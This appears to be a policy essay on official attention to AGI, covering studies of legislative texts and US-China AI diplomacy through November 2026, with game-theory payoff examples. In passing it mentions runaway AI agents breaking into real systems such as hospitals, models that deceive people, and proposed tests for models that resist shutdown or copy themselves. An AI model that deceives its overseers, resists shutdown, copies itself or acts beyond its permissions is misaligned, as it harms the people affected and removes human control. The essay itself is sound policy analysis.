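Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* codes 147 AI-related provisions that the US Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most of them order studies, provide support, bring people together or call for further rules. Few impose concrete requirements on AI systems, and fewer mention risks or harms than propose ways to support or govern AI. Security is the risk mentioned most often, which Emerging Technology Observatory attributes largely to the fact that 111 of the 147 provisions come from annual defence acts. The act for 2023 had the largest share of AI provisions, and Congress had written nearly all of it before ChatGPT came out. The collection ends nine months before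 Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI, so it omits the most relevant provision.

A larger project uses language models to code the wider collection from which those laws come. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) began with more than 950 documents, and an April 2026 update brought the total above 1,000. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Subdomain*, the risks covered by the most documents include security flaws, unreliable systems and loss of privacy. Those covered by the fewest include the centralisation of power and risks from many interacting AIs. AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, the category nearest to loss of control, is in neither group.

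In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map*, the project's researchers withdraw one of their own results because the model misapplied the category "governance failure". They warn that most of the documents are American and that the model tends to find coverage that isn't there. The original test compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents.

That tendency would be much worse for a rare subject like AGI. Suppose 100 speeches in 100,000 discuss AGI, and a model finds all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 1,100 speeches, roughly 1,000 of them wrongly. Chueri and Törnberg reduced this problem by searching for terms first and classifying only the matches.

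*What Washington Says About AGI* comes closest to a census of legislators. Its writer used one language model to search the web for statements about AI by every member of Congress, and another to score how seriously each member took AGI. The first model found no substantial quotations for 151 members. About 20 members, roughly 4% of Congress, seemed to take AGI seriously, with no clear difference between the parties. Those most worried about a threat to humanity were mostly Democrats.

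Even 20 is a generous count. The post lists 21 members and quotes all but one of them, but only three of the quotations in the list mention AGI or superintelligence. Representative Eric Burlison is included for calling AI one of the century's most consequential transformations, a view many economists would accept. Seven of the 21 are included mainly because they want to beat China or see AI as a strategic contest, not because they fear the technology. The writer checked the quotations and some of the scores, and calls the scores noisy.

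None of these researchers counted "AGI" or "superintelligence" through the whole record of Congress or the British Parliament, or surveyed officials or legislators about when they expect AGI. The Council on Foreign Relations and the Forecasting Research Institute have polled experts instead. A minister may expect AGI at a very different date from any in the ministry's documents, and counting words in those documents would not reveal this.

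### Before and after 2022

| Study | Texts | Can it show change since 2022? | Check on the coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bucher and colleagues | 22 European strategies | No, they end in 2020 | Interviews and sentiment software |
| Koundouri and colleagues | Laws, plans and guidance | No, one snapshot | None reported |
| Iluobe and Selvan | 35 statements, 14 strategies | No, one snapshot | None reported |
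| Antoine and Chalmers | 56 strategies | No, latest document only | None reported |
| Zhumadilov | Strategies from 86 countries | Its years allow it | Human validation |
| Chueri and Törnberg | 1.5 million speeches | Only from 2023 | 728 human-coded items |
| *What Washington Says About AGI* | Statements by members of Congress | No, one snapshot | Spot checks by the writer |

The counts support a rise in parliamentary attention to AI since 2023, but they can't be used to estimate a rise in attention to AGI. Comparing Bucher and colleagues' study of European strategies with Iluobe and Selvan's study of African ones wouldn't give an estimate either, because the studies cover different countries and use different coding rules.

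On most other points these studies agree with close reading. Governments write mainly about growth, capacity and adoption, and when they write about risk they usually mean familiar hazards. The post on Congress and the commission's call for a race to AGI are consistent with this, since some American politicians who take AGI seriously mostly want to get there first. The two methods clearly disagree about whether official texts mention AGI at all, and close reading is right about this, because a sentence in an official text from 2021 mentions it.

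Close reading is also the only one of the two methods that has found the recent changes in China's safety frameworks. TC260 added a few sentences on self-improving AI and human survival to a long document about data, content and cybersecurity. Those sentences are such a small share of the document that a word count would barely show the change.

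## Whether shared language has led to coordination

American and Chinese companies build almost all of the most capable AI models, so a worldwide limit on AI would need both governments to accept it. Both governments have said for years that people should stay in control of AI, but since 2023 they have cooperated much less than those statements would suggest.

### From San Francisco to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the American think tank Brookings, calls the meeting a mismatch because the White House and State Department sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

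In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定). According to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026), the two leaders also undertook to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Chinese scholars at Tsinghua University call the understanding a clear red line (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). But according to Malay Mail (2026), little further cooperation followed.

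The Lima understanding covers the decision to launch but not the systems that inform it. If an AI warning system wrongly reported an attack and a president ordered a launch in response, neither country would have violated the understanding. Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua scholars, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. Qi Haotian, who contributed to the same collection, writes that AI enters military decisions at many points, so keeping it out of the launch decision isn't enough.

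CCTV News retells a CNN report from September 2026 that shows the problem on a smaller scale. A chatbot used by an American intelligence analyst misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. Although people were in charge throughout, US forces nearly boarded the ship. They were preparing to do so when an officer looked at the report again and found that AI had helped write it.

### Three summits in 2026

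When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Biden and Xi had agreed to one two and a half years earlier. Stan's (2026) headline, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, is a fair example of the sceptical view.

China and the US first held the new AI dialogue in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The negotiators discussing AI safety were therefore also working on tariffs. They have better access to their leaders than technical experts do, but they can trade a safety measure for something unrelated. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides wanted an emergency hotline and a common understanding of major risks such as runaway agents (Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話*,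 2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists, as its seventh item, an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs and called the Chinese statement "light on details" (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

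Both governments confirmed the channel but named the talks differently. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and reported that Xi had agreed to use that term (Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's list includes neither the term nor the agreement to use it.

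Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails", while BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails". The two leaders discussed superintelligence but did not go into what it means. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

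Bessent first described that agreement as covering "any military decisions", then "major military actions". The first would include a drone choosing a target, but the second probably would not. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in Lima, because an officer who approves every recommendation a machine makes is still involved. According to a headline to Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

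China's readout contains no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries "should" strengthen coordination against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, which is one leader's proposal. The readout mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions.

| Claim | American account | Chinese account |
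| --- | --- | --- |
| People decide on nuclear use, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed |
| Talks to continue by November 2026 | Agreed, as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | Agreed, as the "AI Dialogue" |
| Both sides to say "super intelligence" | Agreed | Not among the eight results |
| Guardrails, November 2026 | Agreed | Not in the readout |
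| People involved in major military decisions, November 2026 | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not in the readout |

Omission from a readout doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong, since Xi may have agreed in conversation to something that his officials did not want to publish. But China can easily drop an unpublished promise, and other governments cannot hold it to one.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. On the day of the meeting, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). As of 24 November, the caption on a column in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still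 described the next AI dialogue as scheduled for that month (Abiri, 2026, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*).

### The same timeline, two outcomes

A shared belief that AGI is near need not lead to cooperation, as an example with invented numbers helps show. Two countries each decide whether to race for AGI or restrain their companies. Both believe racing would have a 50% chance of producing AGI within a few years. Racing costs a country 1 unit in money and chips.

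If AGI arrives, a country that raced alone gains a lead worth L, and its rival loses L. If both raced, neither has a lead. Each country that races also imposes an expected harm H on each country, where H is the chance of losing control of the AI multiplied by the damage.

If the rival restrains itself, racing brings 0.5 × (L − H) − 1 and restraint brings 0. If the rival races, racing brings 0.5 × (−2H) − 1 and restraint brings 0.5 × (−L − H). The difference between racing and restraint is 0.5 × (L − H) − 1 in both cases, so the best choice doesn't depend on what the rival does.

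The table gives one country's payoffs. In the first column, both countries mainly fear losing the lead (L = 10, H = 4). In the second, they mainly fear losing control (L = 4, H = 10). In the third, L and H are the same as in the second, but the harm is assumed to be 10 whether one country races or both do.

| Outcome | Fear of losing the lead | Fear of losing control | Fear of losing control, one racer as dangerous as two |
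| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| Its rival races alone | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| Both race | −5 | −11 | −6 |

Two countries that mainly fear losing the lead will both race and end up with a payoff of −5 each, although both would prefer the 0 they would get from mutual restraint. Two countries with the same beliefs about timing that mainly fear losing control will both hold back, even without a treaty.

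Believing that AGI is nearer strengthens whichever fear is already larger. If the chance of AGI were 10% instead of 50%, racing alone would be worth −0.4 to a country that fears losing the lead, so it would not race. It starts racing once the chance passes one in six. For a country in the second column, raising the chance from 10% to 50% lowers the value of racing from −1.6 to −4.

In the third column, each country prefers mutual restraint, but if it expects its rival to race, it does better by racing too (−6) than by holding back (−7). Its choice therefore depends on whether it trusts its rival to hold back.

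Real governments differ from one another, are divided internally and want other things that these numbers leave out, but the example still helps show which evidence would matter. Neither kind of country races while AGI looks unlikely to arrive soon. Once a government expects AGI soon, the timeline alone no longer predicts whether it will cooperate. Its choice then depends mostly on whether it fears losing control more than losing the lead.

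### Recognising a common interest

Many people in the safety community hope that rivals who describe a danger in the same way will notice that they both want to avoid it. Geoffrey Hinton told CCTV News that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that, likewise, no country wants AI to take over. Sun hopes that thinking about shared risks could turn the two countries from "technological competitors" into "co-risk bearers".

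In the example, this works in the third column, where the two countries are frightened and only need to believe each other, but not in the first, where a country races even if it fully understands the danger.

The incident channel is the best evidence that shared language has led to coordination. The runaway agents Bessent described are close to the behaviour that TC260 had described in its safety framework a week earlier, and the two governments then agreed on a way to tell each other about such events. Experts had also helped prepare for the agreement. Tsinghua and Brookings have held fourteen rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019 and have published reports on terminology. Xiao Qian, who has taken part in such talks, finds that experts on both sides have similar worries whatever their politics.

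The timing fits less well with the idea that shared language led to coordination. China and the United States both accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley in November 2023, but they didn't agree on a channel until nearly three years later, after a summer in which AI agents broke into real systems. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union had known for years that a nuclear war would ruin both countries, but they set up their hotline only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

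The American side also agreed to the channel without publicly adopting the shared language. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the talks went on while he publicly rejected guardrails. Officials who disagree about extinction can still want a number to call when an AI agent from the other country breaks into a hospital's computer systems. For this kind of cooperation, a shared practical problem seems to have mattered more than shared vocabulary.

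### Words that cost nothing

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect payoffs or bind the sender. In the example, a country that mainly fears losing the lead gets −5 if both race and 2 if it races alone. It would therefore gain 7 by persuading its rival to hold back, and it could try to do so by warning the rival about loss of control. A country that sincerely fears losing control would send the same warning, so the rival learns very little from it.

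Both sides seem to discount each other's warnings in this way. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese diplomats had already treated Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. On 12 November a China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), criticised the United States for advocating cooperation on AI while limiting high-tech exports to China. The Commerce Department tightened those limits four days later.

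The sacrifices each government has made are more informative than its statements. The chip limits reduced American companies' sales, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' concern that the new curbs would test the truce with China. Bessent also said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy with a licence, because China is trying to build its own supply. If so, China is giving up computing power now to depend less on the United States later. Both governments made these sacrifices for the lead or for independence, while their statements about safety have so far required almost none.

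That is a strong reason not to read much into the speeches, but it doesn't show what the governments fear. A government terrified of losing control might also restrict a rival's chips to slow it down. Bessent gave a different reason, that American labs need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

The nuclear understanding also required little of either government, since neither leader wanted to hand launch decisions to a machine. The incident channel may be harder to use than it was to agree to. A government that uses it has to admit, perhaps before the press finds out, that one of its companies lost control of something, and it gives a rival information about its weaknesses. The first serious incident that embarrasses one of the governments will be a much better test of the agreement than anything in the September announcements.

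### Belief in AGI and the race

The opposite worry is that officials who become convinced AGI is near will go faster. The US-China commission's proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project is the clearest American example. In military AI, Qi describes each side taking the other's deployments as pressure and spending more to catch up, until the two "win the race but lose security". Qi considers this worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which two countries that only want to be safe frighten each other by arming, because both also want to change the balance in their own favour.

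On the public record, though, the start of the rivalry between the United States and China did not depend on a belief in AGI. In 2017, China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The United States imposed its first broad limits on selling AI chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Neither government has published a forecast of AGI that could explain the new chip limits. Bessent's argument about cyberattacks does not depend on AGI arriving.

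Lu Chuanying, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, doubts that the two countries are in the same race. In Lu's account, the United States treats AGI as the ultimate goal and relies on a few companies to push models as far as possible, while China spreads AI through factories and public services and treats general ability as a kind of infrastructure. Lu also writes that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI", which supports translating *tongyong* in the plans as "general-purpose". That reading is harder to maintain for the latest five-year plan, and Chinese companies pursuing self-improving models don't fit Lu's description of China's approach well.

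The argument is plausible as a warning, but the evidence that this has already happened is weak. The argument would be stronger if either government adopted a short timeline in an official plan and raised spending in response. The Pentagon committee's report on AGI, due by the end of January 2027, could be the first test.

### The hopeful memo

MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, published in July 2026 before the incident channel existed, argues that China has signalled willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. It cites Xi's speeches, China's UN proposals and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition" among countries would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. It also describes China's AI safety body, whose leaders include Zeng Yi and the computer scientist Andrew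 Yao. Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and has called for attention to existential risks.

The memo is a good answer to the claim that China refuses to discuss the subject. Two months after its publication, Beijing agreed to a channel for AI incidents, which would have surprised readers of the memo less than readers of most American commentary. The later *Qiushi* essay contains another statement of the kind MIRI had collected.

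Nearly all the memo's evidence consists of statements, however. The only joint commitments it cites are the nuclear understanding and the Bletchley Declaration, and neither has a means of checking compliance. Some of the most alarming quotations come from scientists, who do not negotiate for the government. None of the government statements offers to halt or cap AI development, as MIRI wants. The memo therefore supports the claim that Chinese officials would be willing to negotiate, but it is much weaker evidence that they would agree to anything that required a large sacrifice.

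A fair comparison would apply the same test to Washington. A Chinese analyst could compile American statements about AI risk, from Bletchley to Bessent's remarks on runaway agents, and conclude that the United States is eager to coordinate. The quotations would all be accurate, but the analyst would have left out the US chip limits.

### The objection that AGI distorts the agenda

Some critics think that officials should not be discussing AGI with each other at all. The subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". Applied to the two powers, the objection would be that the idea of AGI leads officials to believe that someone can permanently win what is ordinary industrial competition. Negotiators might also spend their time on hypothetical machines instead of existing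 problems, such as chatbots misreading intelligence about ships.

The renaming of AI is some evidence for the objection. China's account of the summit included one sentence on AI incidents, while the White House counted an agreement about vocabulary as a result. The two leaders then discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without defining it. After Trump's order in September, the word could refer to almost any software, so their shared interest in it does not commit them to anything.

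The agreements themselves look undistorted. The subjects both governments confirm are nuclear decisions, incidents involving today's systems and further talks. None of these depends on AGI arriving, so even people who think it never will could support them all.

The objection is strongest against the arguments for racing to build AGI, where people worried about extinction have reason to agree with much of it. Spending heavily to reach AGI first is wasteful if AGI is an illusion, and reckless if it is real and uncontrollable.

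### Steps that would count

Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to Chinese state media, published an unusually practical list of issues for the November dialogue in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. China and the US would first have to agree on what makes a risk "major" and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government doesn't comply. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that there had been too little time in September to work out such details.

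Incident reporting is the closest of these steps to happening, because the channel exists at least on paper. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News he understood that it was already running. As evidence, outsiders could look for a published list of reportable incidents, a named office on each side and a reporting deadline set in hours. A case in which one government told the other about an incident before journalists reported it would be stronger evidence.

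Shared tests would require more of both sides. Gilad Abiri suggests in the Caixin column that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. If both governments required the same test for models that resist shutdown or copy themselves, and exchanged the results, each could learn something about the other's models that it couldn't learn from a speech. Tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons would be harder to share, since a good test can also show which methods work.

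Verified limits are the hardest kind of coordination and the most important for people who want a slowdown. In the earlier example of countries that mainly fear losing the lead, a country that breaks an agreement to restrain itself gains 2. If its rival catches it in time and races too, it loses 5 instead. If the chance of being caught is d, cheating is worth 2 − 7d on average, which is negative once d passes about 29%. With these numbers, inspectors could miss some violations and still deter cheating, but they would have to catch enough of them early enough for the rival to respond and close the gap.

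Sun admits that nuclear systems are too sensitive for much openness soon, and that mistrust and the difficulty of verification already hold back arms control. Inspectors need something they can count, and the chips and electricity used for large training runs are easier to observe than a model's goals. The new American limits on rented chips may even help with verification, because enforcing them requires officials to find out who is using computing power in overseas data centres. A treaty on training runs would need some of the same records, but China would have to supply them willingly.

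| Step | What outsiders could observe | Position by late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | A list of incidents, a deadline, a report made before the press has it | Channel agreed, details left for later talks |
| Regular dialogue | Repeated meetings of the same officials on the same agenda | One session in September, another due in November |
| Shared tests | The same test in both countries, with results exchanged | Proposed by scholars |
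| Verified limits | A cap on something measurable, with inspection | Not among the announced agreements |
| Human control of weapons | The same sentence in both governments' texts, then a way to check it | Same position on nuclear use, only an American account of the rest |

The Paris Call also promises shared warnings of serious incidents, but neither the United States nor China signed it, so it can't replace these steps. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If both governments' accounts of that meeting included the same sentence about military AI, that would be a modest improvement on Shenzhen and would require very little of them.
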